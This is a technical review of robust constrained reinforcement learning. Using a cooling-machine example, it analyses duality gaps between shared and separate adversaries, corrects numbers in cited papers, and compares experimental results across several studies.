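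The cooling machine has a duality gap even though its worst models are the same for every policy. Reward is always lowest at q = 0.75 and heat is always highest at q = 0.25, so each set of worst-case frequencies is the convex set of a single known model. But one policy has to produce the frequencies in both models. The table shows an attempt to average "never cool" (x = 0) and "always try to cool" (x = 1) with equal weights.

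| Policy | Guaranteed reward | Worst-case heat |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 1 | 1.455 | 1.778 |
| Average of these two rows | 1.727 | 1.889 |
| x = 8/19 | 1.727 | 1.900 |
| x = 8/17 | 1.700 | 1.889 |

No value of x achieves both averages. At x = 8/19 the machine earns the average reward but produces too much heat, and at x = 8/17 it produces the average heat but earns too little.

### A convex curve below its chord

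A result can be true even if its proof fails, and Wang and colleagues' lemma does not establish whether the duality gap can be positive. Ma shows that it can be, using the two-state example on which the cooling machine is based.

As x rises from 0 to 1, the machine's worst-case heat h = 4/(2 + 0.25x) falls from 2 to 16/9, and its guaranteed reward 4/(2 + 0.75x) falls from 2 to 16/11. Eliminating x gives the best guaranteed reward under a heat limit h:

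w(h) = h/(3 − h)

The slope of this curve is 3/(3 − h)², which rises from about 2.01 at the left end to 3 at the right. The curve is therefore convex and lies below the chord between its ends. If the operator knew q, reward would equal heat, so the curve would be the straight line w(h) = h and there would be no gap.

For a heat limit of 1.9, the separate Lagrangian of a policy with worst-case heat h is

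w(h) − λ(h − 1.9)

This is also convex in h, so its maximum is always at one of the two ends:

x = 0: 2 − 0.1λ

x = 1: 16/11 + (11/90)λ

The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at λ = 27/11 ≈ 2.455, which is the slope of the chord. The best dual bound is then 193/110 ≈ 1.7545, the height of the chord at 1.9. The true optimum is the height of the curve at the same point, 19/11 ≈ 1.7273, so the gap is 3/110 ≈ 0.0273. Other heat limits give the following values.

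| Heat limit | True optimum (curve) | Best dual bound (chord) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/9 | 1.4545 | 1.4545 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 1.5000 | 1.5091 | 0.0091 |
| 1.85 | 1.6087 | 1.6318 | 0.0231 |
| 1.90 | 1.7273 | 1.7545 | 0.0273 |
| 1.95 | 1.8571 | 1.8773 | 0.0201 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Slater's condition holds, because always trying to cool keeps the heat at or below 1.778, but duality still fails. The condition does limit the multiplier. If some policy satisfies the constraint with margin ζ, and one-step rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues prove that the best multiplier is at most 2/(ζ(1 − γ)). For the machine this bound is about 33, far above the actual best multiplier of 27/11.

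The duality gap of 0.0273 is only 1.6% of the optimum, but an operator who takes her policy from the dual can lose much more. At λ = 27/11, two policies maximise the Lagrangian. One never cools and exceeds the heat limit under every q. The other always tries to cool and guarantees a reward of only 1.455, which is 0.273 below the optimum, or ten times the gap. The optimal policy, x = 8/19, has a lower Lagrangian than either, and no other multiplier makes it the maximiser.

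A primal-dual method that updates x by gradient steps and λ more slowly never settles on this machine. It behaves as follows:

1. While the operator never cools, the heat is 0.1 above the limit and λ rises. Cooling a little starts to pay only when λ passes 3, and x then climbs all the way to 1.
2. While she always tries to cool, the heat is 0.122 below the limit and λ falls. Cooling a little less starts to pay only when λ drops below about 2.01, and x then returns to 0.

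Because λ rises more slowly than it falls, the method spends about 55% of its time at x = 0 and 45% at x = 1. Ma rightly notes that a positive duality gap does not by itself rule out convergence of a primal-dual algorithm, but this simple version cycles.

The gap can be larger in other machines of the same kind. With γ = 0.99 and q between 0.05 and 1, a machine that never cools has a reward of 100 and a heat of 100. If the heat limit is 98, the best guaranteed reward is 71.0 and the best dual bound is 78.9, which is 11% too high.

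This failure is consistent with Grand-Clément's strong duality for robust MDPs without constraints, which concerns the order of optimizing over policies and models, whereas Lagrangian duality concerns the order of policies and multipliers. Grand-Clément's duality holds for the machine when only reward matters, since never cooling earns 2 for every q.

### The numbers in the original counterexample

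Ma states the limit as a minimum ρ on the discounted cooling time, with ρ = 0.1 matching a heat limit of 1.9. For this machine, Ma's general formulas reduce to

true optimum = 2 − 3ρ/(1 + ρ)

best dual bound = 2 − (27/11)ρ

At ρ = 0.1 they give 19/11 and 193/110, in agreement with the values above.

The paper's numerical illustration reports a gap of 21/22, which is wrong because it uses ρ = 1, an infeasible value far above the guaranteed maximum of 2/9. The formula for the optimal policy then gives x = 8, although x is a probability. The formulas for the two values give 1/2 and −5/11, which differ by 21/22. The correct dual bound at ρ = 1 is minus infinity, since every policy violates the constraint and raising λ lowers every policy's Lagrangian without limit.

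The sign of the gap is also wrong. Ma defines the gap as the true optimum minus the dual bound, which by weak duality can never be positive. With ρ = 0.1 it is −3/110. The revised paper corrects an unrelated error in the convergence bound but still gives 21/22.

The theorem holds despite these errors. The gap, defined as the dual bound minus the true optimum, is positive for every ρ strictly between 0 and 2/9, so strong duality fails for stationary randomised policies. The largest gap on this machine is about 0.0273, at ρ ≈ 0.106, so the gap at ρ = 0.1 is close to the maximum.

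Wang and colleagues warn that strong duality may not hold, and they justify solving the dual problem by weak duality alone. Ma also writes that their algorithm assumes strong duality, which is incorrect. Wang and colleagues do describe the dual's solution too generously when they call it a sub-optimal solution of the constrained problem, because in the machine example it can be the policy that never cools.

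### Strong duality with mixed policies

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* appears to say the opposite. There is no contradiction, because Zhang and colleagues prove strong duality for a different set of policies. They start with deterministic policies and let the decision-maker draw one at random at the beginning of each episode and follow it to the end. If the draw selects policy πᵢ with probability αᵢ, they define the guaranteed reward of the mixed policy as

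Σᵢ αᵢ · min over P of V(πᵢ,P)

and they treat the constraint in the same way. Both quantities are linear in the probabilities αᵢ, so the constrained problem is convex and has a zero gap under Slater's condition.

The machine has two deterministic policies that matter, never cooling and always trying to cool. Mixing them gives every point on the chord. If the operator draws "never cool" with probability 0.55 and "always try" with probability 0.45, her worst-case heat and guaranteed reward are

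0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 16/9 = 1.9

0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 16/11 ≈ 1.7545

She therefore attains the dual bound. These are also the shares of time that the cycling primal-dual method spends on the two policies.

Drawing a policy once does better than tossing a coin at every step because the operator remembers the result of the draw. If she instead tosses a coin at every step in the running state and tries to cool 45% of the time (x = 0.45), she guarantees a reward of only 1.711 with a worst-case heat of 1.893. With the single draw, the machine spends less time running in the runs where she always tries to cool, especially if q is high. Averaged over all runs, her visit frequencies match those of x ≈ 0.373 when q = 0.75 and those of x ≈ 0.421 when q = 0.25. She therefore tries to cool less often in the model where cooling interrupts production most, which no fixed x can do.

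The mixed policy meets the heat limit of 1.9 only on average over the draw. In 55% of episodes the operator follows a policy whose expected heat is 2 under every plausible model, and she knows this as soon as she has made the draw. If she runs the machine for a single episode, or needs each policy she uses to respect the limit, the mixed policy is not acceptable and 1.7273 remains the relevant optimum.

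### Before or after the draw

In Zhang and colleagues' definition, each policy πᵢ has its own worst model, so the adversary chooses after the policy is drawn. If the adversary had to choose before the draw, the guaranteed reward would be the minimum over P of Σᵢ αᵢ V(πᵢ,P), which is at least as high as under their definition, and the worst-case cost would be no higher. Their guarantees therefore also hold when the true model doesn't depend on the draw.

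On the machine the timing makes no difference, since q does not affect a machine that never cools. A change to the driver's problem shows that it can matter. Suppose airport jobs earn 1 and use no fuel, while town jobs earn 2 and use 1 litre, and the driver may use at most 0.4 litres in the worst case. The driver always accepts airport jobs and draws in advance, with equal probability, whether to accept town jobs:

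- If the driver accepts town jobs, the reward is 2 − g, which is lowest at g = 0.8, where it is 1.2.
- If the driver refuses them, the reward is g, which is lowest at g = 0.2, where it is 0.2.

If the adversary moves after the draw, the guaranteed reward is the average, 0.7. If it moves before the draw, the reward is 1 for every g. The worst-case fuel use is 0.4 litres in both cases.

A stationary policy that accepts half of the town jobs at random also earns 1 for every g and uses at most 0.4 litres. In Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, no mixture of deterministic policies that respects the limit earns more than 0.7. As they say, their policy class is larger than the class of deterministic policies, but its optimum can be lower than that of stationary randomised policies. For a related reason, Ma objects that their result concerns a different problem from the classical one, in which a policy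 may randomise at every state.

Strong duality also holds for mixed policies if the adversary chooses a model before the policy is drawn. For each model, the reward and cost are linear in the draw probabilities, so the lowest reward across models is concave and the highest cost is convex. But their algorithm requires the Lagrangian to be an average of separate values for each policy, and in this case it no longer is.

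### What the algorithm needs

In each round, the algorithm finds a deterministic policy that maximises the separate Lagrangian for the current λ, then adjusts λ. It stops when its upper and lower bounds on the optimum differ by less than a tolerance ω, and returns a policy drawn uniformly from those of all rounds. With a standard update for λ, this takes on the order of 1/ω² rounds if the algorithm finds the best policy and evaluates the bounds exactly each time.

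Ganguly and colleagues point out that the policy class grows with the number of rounds, because the result is an ensemble of everything learned so far. This growth comes from the algorithm rather than from mixing itself. With m cost limits, the best mixture needs at most m + 1 policies, so two are enough for the machine.

Finding the best policy for a fixed λ is the hard step. Zhang and colleagues' duality result covers general sa-rectangular sets, but their provably efficient method for this step covers only contamination sets with a fail state. They suggest that extra conditions might make other sets tractable, but don't identify any.

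### When one model is worst for everything

With a contamination set and a suitable fail state, both adversaries choose the same model. The problem then reduces to an ordinary constrained MDP, where the duality gap is already zero for stationary randomised policies. Strong duality therefore does not depend on mixed policies in the one case where Zhang and colleagues have a provably efficient algorithm.

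The same reasoning applies to any uncertainty set in which one model P* gives both the lowest reward and the highest cost under every policy. The constrained problem is then to maximise V(π,P*) subject to C(π,P*) ≤ d, and the duality gap is zero by the linear-programming argument for a known model.

A broken machine that needs a mechanic is an example. At each step the operator calls one with probability x, each call costs 1, and the repair succeeds with probability q between 0.25 and 0.75. Once repaired, the machine earns 1 per step forever. With γ = 1/2,

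V = 2xq/(1 + xq)

C = 2x/(1 + xq)

For every x, reward is lowest and cost highest at q = 0.25, where V = C/4, so the curve of guaranteed reward against worst-case cost is a straight line. With a cost limit of 1, the best policy is x = 4/7, which guarantees a reward of 0.25. The best multiplier, 1/4, gives a dual bound of 0.25 as well.

If each policy has a model that is worst for both reward and cost, the shared and separate Lagrangians agree. But if that model differs between policies, the problem no longer reduces to a single known model, so this argument does not rule out a duality gap.

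## What does the dual problem with one shared adversary solve?

The dual problem with a shared adversary gives the reward of a decision-maker who learns the transition model before choosing a policy. For the cooling machine with a heat limit of 1.9, this reward is 1.9, but a stationary policy that must work for every q can guarantee only 1.7273. The two rewards differ because the dual fixes the multiplier λ before the policy. If λ is fixed after the policy, shared and separate adversaries define the same problem.

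### Choosing λ after the policy

Let w be the true optimum, the highest guaranteed reward among policies that meet the limit under every plausible model. Write L_sh and L_sep for the shared and separate Lagrangians. Then

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L_sh(π,λ) = max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L_sep(π,λ) = w

The first expression is the "related" problem that Bossens and Nitanda train on. It equals w because any violation makes the value minus infinity, while a safe policy keeps its guaranteed reward. The separate Lagrangian gives the same result, because it is never larger than the shared one and, for a safe policy, is also smallest at λ = 0.

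The August 2025 version states that this expression is equivalent to a problem whose constraint, as printed, uses the same model as the objective. The two are equivalent only if the constraint must hold under every model. For example, the policy x = 8/57 meets the heat limit under the model that gives it the lowest reward but exceeds the limit at q = 0.25, so the expression gives it a value of minus infinity.

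Capping λ replaces the ban with a finite penalty. With λ at most 10, the best policy for the machine is x ≈ 0.355. This policy has a value of 1.765, slightly above the true optimum, and the machine's heat can reach 1.915. A higher cap brings both the value and the maximum heat closer to those of the safe policy.

### Choosing λ before the policy

A dual method works in the opposite order. Bossens writes his objective this way, with the minimum over λ outside the maximum over policies. Let D_sep and D_sh be the dual values with separate and shared adversaries:

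D_sep = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L_sep(π,λ)

D_sh = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L_sh(π,λ)

They always satisfy

w ≤ D_sep ≤ D_sh

The left inequality is weak duality, which holds because the best safe policy's separate Lagrangian is at least w for every λ. The right inequality holds because L_sh is at least L_sep for every policy and every λ, and maximizing over policies and then minimizing over λ preserves the inequality.

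For the machine, reward equals heat under every q, so the expression that the shared adversary minimises is

V − λ(V − 1.9) = (1 − λ)V + 1.9λ

As found earlier from the robust Bellman equation, the best policy is never to cool if λ is below 1 and to try cooling at every step if λ is above 1. The values of these policies are 2 − 0.1λ and about 1.778 + 0.122λ, respectively. The two lines meet at λ = 1, so D_sh = 1.9. At that multiplier V drops out, and every policy has the value 1.9 under every model. This includes the policy that never cools, whose heat is 2 for every q, so an operator cannot use the exact solution of the shared dual to decide how often to cool.

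The same calculation works for other heat limits:

| Heat limit | True optimum | Separate dual | Shared dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/9 | 1.4545 | 1.4545 | 1.7778 |
| 1.85 | 1.6087 | 1.6318 | 1.8500 |
| 1.90 | 1.7273 | 1.7545 | 1.9000 |
| 1.95 | 1.8571 | 1.8773 | 1.9500 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The shared dual is furthest from the true optimum at 16/9, the tightest limit that the operator can guarantee. The separate dual has no gap there. To meet this limit, the operator has to try to cool at every step. This gives up reward if q turns out to be high, because an operator who knew q was high would cool less.

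A large λ would keep violations small, but the dual problem minimizes its value over λ. On this machine the minimum is at λ = 1, where the penalty exactly offsets the extra reward from running hot.

### The value of knowing the model

Let w_P be the best reward under the cost limit when the decision-maker knows that the model is P. If no policy meets the limit under P, set w_P to minus infinity. For a convex, compact, rectangular uncertainty set,

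D_sh = min over P in U of w_P

The proof reorders the three optimisations, with L(π,λ,P) standing for V(π,P) − λ(C(π,P) − d):

D_sh = min over λ of max over π of min over P of L(π,λ,P)

= min over λ of min over P of max over π of L(π,λ,P)

= min over P of min over λ of max over π of L(π,λ,P)

= min over P of w_P

The second line swaps the policy and the adversary. For a fixed λ, L is the value of the single reward r − λc plus a constant, so the minimax theorem for robust MDPs applies, which Grand-Clément calls strong duality. The theorem relies on the robust Bellman equation, whose expression at each state is separately linear in the action probabilities and the transition probabilities, so the maximum and minimum can be swapped over convex, compact sets. The third line swaps two minima, which is always allowed. The last line applies linear-programming duality to an ordinary constrained MDP,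 separately for each P.

Without rectangularity or convexity, the second line can fail, because in general a maximum of minima is only at most the minimum of the maxima. The full chain is then

w ≤ D_sep ≤ D_sh ≤ min over P of w_P

Grand-Clément's example shows why it matters whether the set of plausible models is convex. The set contains two models, which reverse the effects of two actions. At γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees a reward of about 2.37, whereas a decision-maker who knows the model always reaches the good state and earns about 4.74. If no cost limit binds, the value of the shared dual is about 2.37 and the smallest known-model reward is about 4.74. Adding all mixtures of the two models makes the set convex. Under the even mixture, both actions reach the good state half of the time, so a decision-maker who knows that this is the model still earns only about 2.37.

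In the cooling problem, q lies in an interval and affects one action in one state, so its set of possible values is convex, compact and rectangular. The value of the shared dual is therefore 1.9, which an operator earns by setting x = 2/(19q). She cannot follow this rule if she has to commit to one x without knowing q.

An ordinary robust problem requires all decisions before the data are known, whereas adjustable robust optimisation lets some decisions depend on the data. The shared dual's value is that of a problem in which the whole policy is adjustable. In Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's linear program, whose coefficients a and b sum to 2, no fixed solution works for every pair (a,b), but each pair has a solution of its own. Adjusting helps here because the coefficients are linked. If a and b could both be 1/2, the program would have no solution for that pair, even if the pair were known before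 choosing.

Knowing the model also brings no benefit if one model P* gives every policy both its lowest reward and its highest cost. The true optimum w is then w_P*, which is at least the smallest known-model reward and so at least D_sh. Since w cannot exceed D_sh, all three values are equal. The broken machine that needs a mechanic is an example. An operator who knows the repair probability q earns q under a cost limit of 1, so the shared dual is 0.25, the same as the guaranteed reward.

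### Can memory close the gap?

The operator of the cooling machine might hope to learn q while running it, by remembering which attempts succeeded. Suppose that she tosses a fair coin at the start. On heads she tries to cool at every step until one attempt succeeds and never tries again, and on tails she never cools. Her expected discounted downtime is

½ · q/(1 + q)

Downtime is 0.1 at q = 0.25, so expected heat there is exactly 1.9. At q = 0.75, downtime is about 0.214 and the reward is 1.786. The policy meets the limit for every q and guarantees a reward of 1.786. This exceeds the separate dual's value of 1.7545 because that dual covers only stationary policies and mixtures of them. The shared dual is also an upper bound for policies with memory, since memory gives no advantage once the model is known.

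No amount of memory reaches 1.9, however. Until the first attempt, the machine simply runs, so the timing of that attempt cannot depend on q. Measured from the moment of the first attempt, the expected discounted downtime is at most 2/9 if q = 0.25, which takes an attempt at every step. If q = 0.75, it is at least 3/8, because the first attempt alone succeeds three times in four. Downtime at q = 0.75 is therefore at least 27/16 times downtime at q = 0.25. The heat limit requires a downtime of at least 0.1 at q = 0.25, so the reward at q = 0.75 is at most

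2 − 0.1 × 27/16 ≈ 1.831

The remaining distance to 1.9 is the value of information that the operator can only get by trying to cool.

### Two Slater conditions

When the model is uncertain, the safe policy that Slater's condition requires may or may not depend on the model, and different versions of Bossens and Nitanda's paper make different choices. Translated to cost limits dⱼ, the August 2025 version assumes a margin ζ > 0 such that

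for every P there is a policy π with Cⱼ(π,P) ≤ dⱼ − ζ for every j

A later version assumes a single safe policy:

there is a policy π with Cⱼ(π,P) ≤ dⱼ − ζ for every P and every j

With one cost limit and a convex, compact, rectangular set, the two conditions are equivalent. The minimax theorem, applied to the cost alone, gives

max over P of min over π of C(π,P) = min over π of max over P of C(π,P)

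The model-by-model condition requires the left side to be at most d − ζ, and the single-policy condition requires the same of the right side. An engineer can check either condition by solving one robust MDP that minimises cost. For the cooling machine, trying to cool at every step achieves the minimum, which is about 1.778 on both sides, so both conditions hold with a margin of 0.122.

With two limits, the model-by-model condition can hold without the condition with one safe policy. Under both the heat limit of 1.9 and the downtime limit of 0.2, the operator can choose x for each q so that heat is 1.85 and downtime is 0.15, which satisfies the model-by-model condition with ζ = 0.05. But no single x meets both limits for every q, so the condition with one safe policy fails and the constrained problem has no feasible stationary policy. The shared dual is still 1.9, because an operator who knows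 q can earn 1.9 within both limits. The separate dual does reflect the infeasibility, because the separate Lagrangian of every stationary policy tends to minus infinity if the multiplier on heat rises 2.5 times as fast as the one on downtime.

The August version states that Slater's condition implies a zero duality gap. This is correct for each known model, and the last line of the proof for D_sh relies on the same kind of duality. But Slater's condition does not guarantee that the shared dual equals the true optimum. With only the heat limit, the machine satisfies both Slater conditions, yet the gap between the two values is 0.173, about 10% of the true optimum. In the later version, Bossens and Nitanda doubt that the gap is zero.

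### What the T^(−1/3) theorem bounds

The main theoretical result of Bossens and Nitanda is a convergence rate of order T^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, when the method estimates values from samples. T counts the calls to the simulator. Their algorithm runs in rounds, and round k has three stages:

1. With the multiplier and the adversary's model fixed, the policy takes several improvement steps. A penalty keeps it close to the policy from the previous round.
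2. The adversary changes the model by gradient steps until it comes within a tolerance of minimising the Lagrangian for the new policy.
3. The algorithm simulates the new policy under the new model and adjusts λ according to how far the cost is from the limit.

The method keeps λ fixed while it improves the policy, so it follows the order of the dual problem rather than the order in the formula equivalent to separate adversaries.

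By the theorem, the algorithm reaches an error of order ε in about 1/ε rounds with about 1/ε² samples each. The total is of order ε⁻³ samples, so a tenfold smaller error takes about a thousand times as many. The analysis assumes exact gradients for the adversary and counts the adversary's iterations instead of samples.

Let π* be an optimal policy for the constrained problem, π_k the policy in round k and P_k the adversary's model in that round. In terms of reward and a cost limit, the theorem bounds two averages over K rounds:

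(1/K) Σ_k [ V(π*,P_k) − V(π_k,P_k) ] ≤ O(ε)

(1/K) Σ_k [ C(π_k,P_k) − d ] ≤ O(ε)

With several constraints, the second bound holds for each one. Neither bound implies that a policy the algorithm returns meets the limit under every model, because P_k approximately minimises the Lagrangian and a different model may be worst for cost.

In the machine example, this can happen even with no error. Suppose that in every round λ = 1, the operator's policy is x = 8/57 and the adversary's model is q = 0.75. Since every model gives the same Lagrangian at λ = 1, the adversary's choice is exactly optimal. Heat under its model is 1.9, so the second average is zero. The policy earns 1.9 there, more than the optimal safe policy's 1.727, so the first bound holds too. The algorithm would also stay at this point, because the multiplier does not move when heat equals the limit, and neither the policy nor the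 adversary can improve a constant Lagrangian. Yet at q = 0.25 the policy's heat is 1.966, which exceeds the limit of 1.9.

Averaging over rounds can also hide violations. Suppose the policy never cools in 55% of the rounds and always tries to cool in the rest, with q = 0.25 throughout. Average heat is then 1.9, but in the rounds where the policy never cools, the machine exceeds the limit by 0.1 whatever q is. The average also doesn't show which policy comes last. An operator could draw one of the K policies at random and use the average as its expected cost, but the theorem supports this only if each policy runs in the model that the adversary chose for it. In the example with x = 8/57, all K policies are the same, so a random draw changes nothing.

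The cost bound does cover the worst case for the mechanic's machine. A repair probability of 0.25 gives both the lowest reward and the highest cost, so it minimises the Lagrangian for every λ. If the adversary finds this model exactly, the theorem bounds the average of the worst-case costs, although a single round can exceed the limit.

The August version adds a third bound, under which the average robust objective of the policies π_k is within O(ε) of the optimum. Its definition of that objective lets λ grow after the policy is fixed, so a single violation of the limit under any model would make the average infinitely bad. Taken literally, the bound would therefore imply that every π_k meets the limit under every model. The proof does not show this, because it replaces the objective with the shared Lagrangian at the current multiplier λ_k, where the penalty for a violation is finite.

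One step in that version's proof of the reward bound also needs more justification. The proof measures the distance between policies using visit frequencies, which change whenever the adversary changes its model. When it adds up these changes over the rounds, it keeps only the difference between the last model and the first. But changes in opposite directions need not cancel, because the policy changes between them, so an adversary that keeps switching between two models could make the total grow with the number of rounds.

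When values and gradients are exact, the August version claims a faster rate of 1/T in general, and exponential convergence if the objective also rewards randomness in the policy. The results behind both rates hold λ fixed, so they describe how quickly a policy approaches the optimum of the shared Lagrangian for that λ. The published version's abstract gives only the T^(−1/3) rate.

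## What have experiments shown about the choice?

Experiments suggest that planning for the worst-case cost reduces constraint violations, but they have not settled whether reward and cost should share an adversary. Bossens compares three ways of choosing one model for both. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* compares using separate worst cases for reward and cost with using a worst case for only one of them. Most other experiments, including Ma's grid world, compare robust with non-robust training. None of these experiments compares shared and separate adversaries using the same algorithm.

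Several papers rank policies by a penalised return. In a test model P, with a fixed weight w, this score is

R_pen = V(π,P) − w · max(0, C(π,P) − d)

The papers usually average the score over many test models, so a high score can mean high reward, low constraint violation or a mixture of the two.

### Separate worst cases over three simulators

The R3C objective ("robust return, robust constraint") of Mankowitz and colleagues is the problem with separate adversaries, with a few simulators as the uncertainty set. Each task has three simulators that differ in one physical parameter, such as the mass of a pole. Training works as follows:

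1. The agent acts only in the unperturbed simulator.
2. After each action, every simulator in the set computes a next state from the current one.
3. The learner keeps one value estimate for return and another for cost. It uses the lowest return and the highest cost among these next states, which may come from different simulators.
4. It improves the policy on return minus λ times cost, and raises λ if the worst-case cost estimate is above the limit.

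The worst simulator can change from step to step, so the adversary may in effect alter the pole's mass mid-episode. The policy step is also approximate, because it uses the same λ in every state, whereas the gradient of the separate Lagrangian needs a different λ in each. Sun and colleagues (2024) object in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that such a non-robust policy step does not guarantee convergence.

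Mankowitz and colleagues used six simulated control tasks: three with a cart and pole, two with a two-legged walker and one with a four-legged robot. They added R3C to two existing learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, and trained each version with five random seeds. The table gives averages over all tasks and test simulators. The highest possible return is 1,000, and the excess is the average cost above the limit.

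| Worst case used for | Return, D4PG | Excess, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Excess, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both, separately (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Using the worst-case return alone barely changed the violations, while using the worst-case cost reduced them by more than a third. Adding worst-case return to worst-case cost raised the average return by 50 points with D4PG and 78 with DMPO, though the reported spreads of 57 to 93 points make these gains less certain. A D4PG variant that averaged the return over the simulators but kept the worst-case cost did almost as well as R3C, with a return of 723 and an excess of 0.12.

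The comparison has no arm with a shared adversary. In the "return only" arm, the learner evaluates cost in the unperturbed simulator, not in the one that is worst for return.

Mankowitz and colleagues evaluated the policies on 55 parameter values, none of which they had used in training, and 39 of these lie outside the range of the training values. For the walker's torso, for instance, the training lengths run from 0.30 to 0.34 and the test lengths from 0.42 to 0.57. The experiment therefore tests how well the policies perform under unfamiliar dynamics, not whether a guarantee holds over the training set. Even with R3C, the average excess of 0.10 is large, because the limit is only 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks.

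### Three ways to choose one model

Bossens trained policies on the model with the worst reward, the model with the worst cost, and the model that minimises V − λC. He also tested his learned adversary, which approximates the third, and a non-robust version that trains on the estimated model. The robust versions use Hoeffding sets with 90% confidence, and every version has 5,000 training episodes and 20 training runs.

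In the inventory task, a shop decides how many items to order, and the constraint discourages orders above a purchasing limit. The tests vary the mean and spread of demand over nine settings. The other two tasks are 5-by-5 grids in which the agent must reach a goal while avoiding costly cells. In tests 1A and 2A, Bossens varied the probability that a move succeeds. In test 1B he perturbed the destinations of randomly chosen moves, and in test 2B half of all moves fail and send the agent in a harmful direction. He plots reward and violation separately but tabulates only the penalised return, with w = 500:

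| Test | Reward-worst | Cost-worst | Lagrangian-worst | Learned adversary | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,843 | −7,812 | 32 | −3,059 | −3,977 |
| Navigation 1A | −4,826 | −200 | −191 | −77 | −134 |
| Navigation 1B | −4,751 | −735 | −274 | −72 | −124 |
| Navigation 2A | −276 | −31 | −317 | −48 | −259 |
| Navigation 2B | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,451 | −1,437 | −1,682 |

Among the three exact worst-case models, the Lagrangian-worst model scores best on inventory management and the first grid, and the cost-worst model scores best on the second grid. The reward-worst model is never best. According to Bossens, the cost-worst model does best on the second grid because avoiding cost is harder there than finding the goal, so guarding against the worst-case cost matters more.

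Test 1A shows why the score alone is not enough to judge a policy. All 20 policies trained on the cost-worst model scored exactly −200. They kept within the cost limit but never reached the goal in the 200 steps allowed. If each step subtracts one point, as this score suggests, the reward lies between −200 and 0. The reward-worst policies' average score of −4,826 then implies that they exceeded the cost limit by 9 to 10 on average. That limit was about 6.9 after Bossens's adjustment for undiscounted test episodes. But the average score has a spread of about 4,500, so a few very bad runs may account for much of the excess.

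The training method matters at least as much as the choice of model. The learned adversary and the exact Lagrangian-worst model have the same objective, but their inventory scores differ by about 3,090 points, and in test 1A the learned adversary scores 114 higher. Bossens attributes the unstable training of the exact methods to abrupt changes in the worst-case model. This could also help explain why cost-worst training did worse than non-robust training on inventory, even though in theory it enforces the limit for every plausible model.

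The uncertainty set is much larger for the first grid than for the second. For the first, Bossens estimated the model from 100 episodes, and the L1 radii run from 0.25 to 0.7. For the second, he used 10,000 episodes in which every move succeeded, and no radius exceeds 0.085. A model in the second set can therefore differ from the estimate by only about four percentage points of probability, while in test 2B the chance of success drops from 100% to 50%. That test lies far outside the uncertainty set, so even a policy with a perfect guarantee over the set could fail it.

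### Robust against non-robust training

Sun and colleagues also use separate adversaries. Their method improves the policy under the reward-worst model and then corrects it under the model that is worst for the constraint. They state the constraint as a minimum on a utility, which becomes a maximum on a cost if the sign changes. In three small tasks, they used uncertainty sets based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and ran each method five times. They compared their method with a non-robust constrained method and with robust value iteration, which ignores the constraint:

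- In a coin-betting game with a radius of 0.1 and a minimum utility of 2.5, only their method met the constraint throughout training. Its reward was close to that of robust value iteration.
- On a 40-node chain with a radius of 0.15 and a minimum utility of 6, all three methods met the constraint, so the task says little about safety.
- On a 4-by-4 frozen lake with a radius of 0.1 and a minimum utility of 0.7, only their method met the constraint. It also earned more than the non-robust constrained method.

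In a fourth task, a simulated robot collects green apples and must limit how much red fruit it picks up. Under Gaussian noise, the robust policy met the constraint and earned much more reward than two non-robust policies. These results support training for the worst case in the constraint as well as in the reward. They do not show whether a shared adversary would have done as well, because neither baseline uses one.

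Bossens and Nitanda later ran a larger comparison, combining a shared adversary with three existing policy optimisers: mirror descent policy optimisation (MDPO), on which they build their own method; the widely used PPO; and a Monte Carlo method called MCPMD, whose robust version is RMCPMD. In their cart-and-pole task, the agent must keep the pole upright while limiting the cart's speed. The parameters in the uncertainty set rescale the predicted next state. They tested the policies by moving these parameters from their central values towards the edges of the set in 11 steps, in all 16 combinations of directions, with ten seeds and 100 evaluations per test.

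The table shows results after 200,000 training steps for the versions with a cost constraint. The average penalty is the return minus the penalised return, so it is the weighted violation.

| Optimiser and training | Return | Penalised return | Average penalty | Lowest penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPO, non-robust | 44.5 | 36.0 | 8.5 | −42.4 |
| MDPO, shared adversary | 41.6 | 38.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
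| PPO, non-robust | 41.0 | 32.0 | 9.0 | −58.2 |
| PPO, shared adversary | 39.4 | 32.1 | 7.3 | −35.6 |
| MCPMD, non-robust | 29.7 | 29.7 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| RMCPMD, shared adversary | 29.4 | 29.1 | 0.3 | 21.9 |

With MDPO, robust training cuts the penalty by about two thirds and lowers the return by 2.9 points. The benefit is smaller with PPO and absent with MCPMD, which already had almost no violations. MDPO also learns much faster. After 20,000 steps, its robust version has a penalised return of 34.2, compared with −39.4 for robust PPO and −287.7 for RMCPMD.

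Their inventory task distinguishes less well between the methods. It has four combinations of directions per step, ten seeds and 50 evaluations per test. After 400,000 training steps, almost every constrained method, robust or not, has a return of about 67 and a penalised return of about −838, so they all violate the constraint heavily. Robust PPO has a slightly worse penalised return of −932. Bossens and Nitanda infer that the estimated environment overlaps a lot with the others in the uncertainty set. In a three-dimensional version, one variant of robust MDPO satisfies every constraint after 400,000 steps except at the highest distortion levels. These exceptions matter for the safety claim because the highest levels lie at or near the edge of the uncertainty set.

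### What the penalised return measures

The penalised return combines reward and violation from the same test model. It is therefore the quantity that a shared adversary minimises, with w in place of λ, except that it ignores any cost below the limit. Bossens sets w to 500, the largest multiplier his training allows. Bossens and Nitanda also report a signed version that gives credit for staying below the limit. Its minimum over the test models is the shared Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier, restricted to those models. They acknowledge that the score matches what the constrained methods optimise. Comparing shared and separate adversaries on this score would therefore favour the shared adversary.

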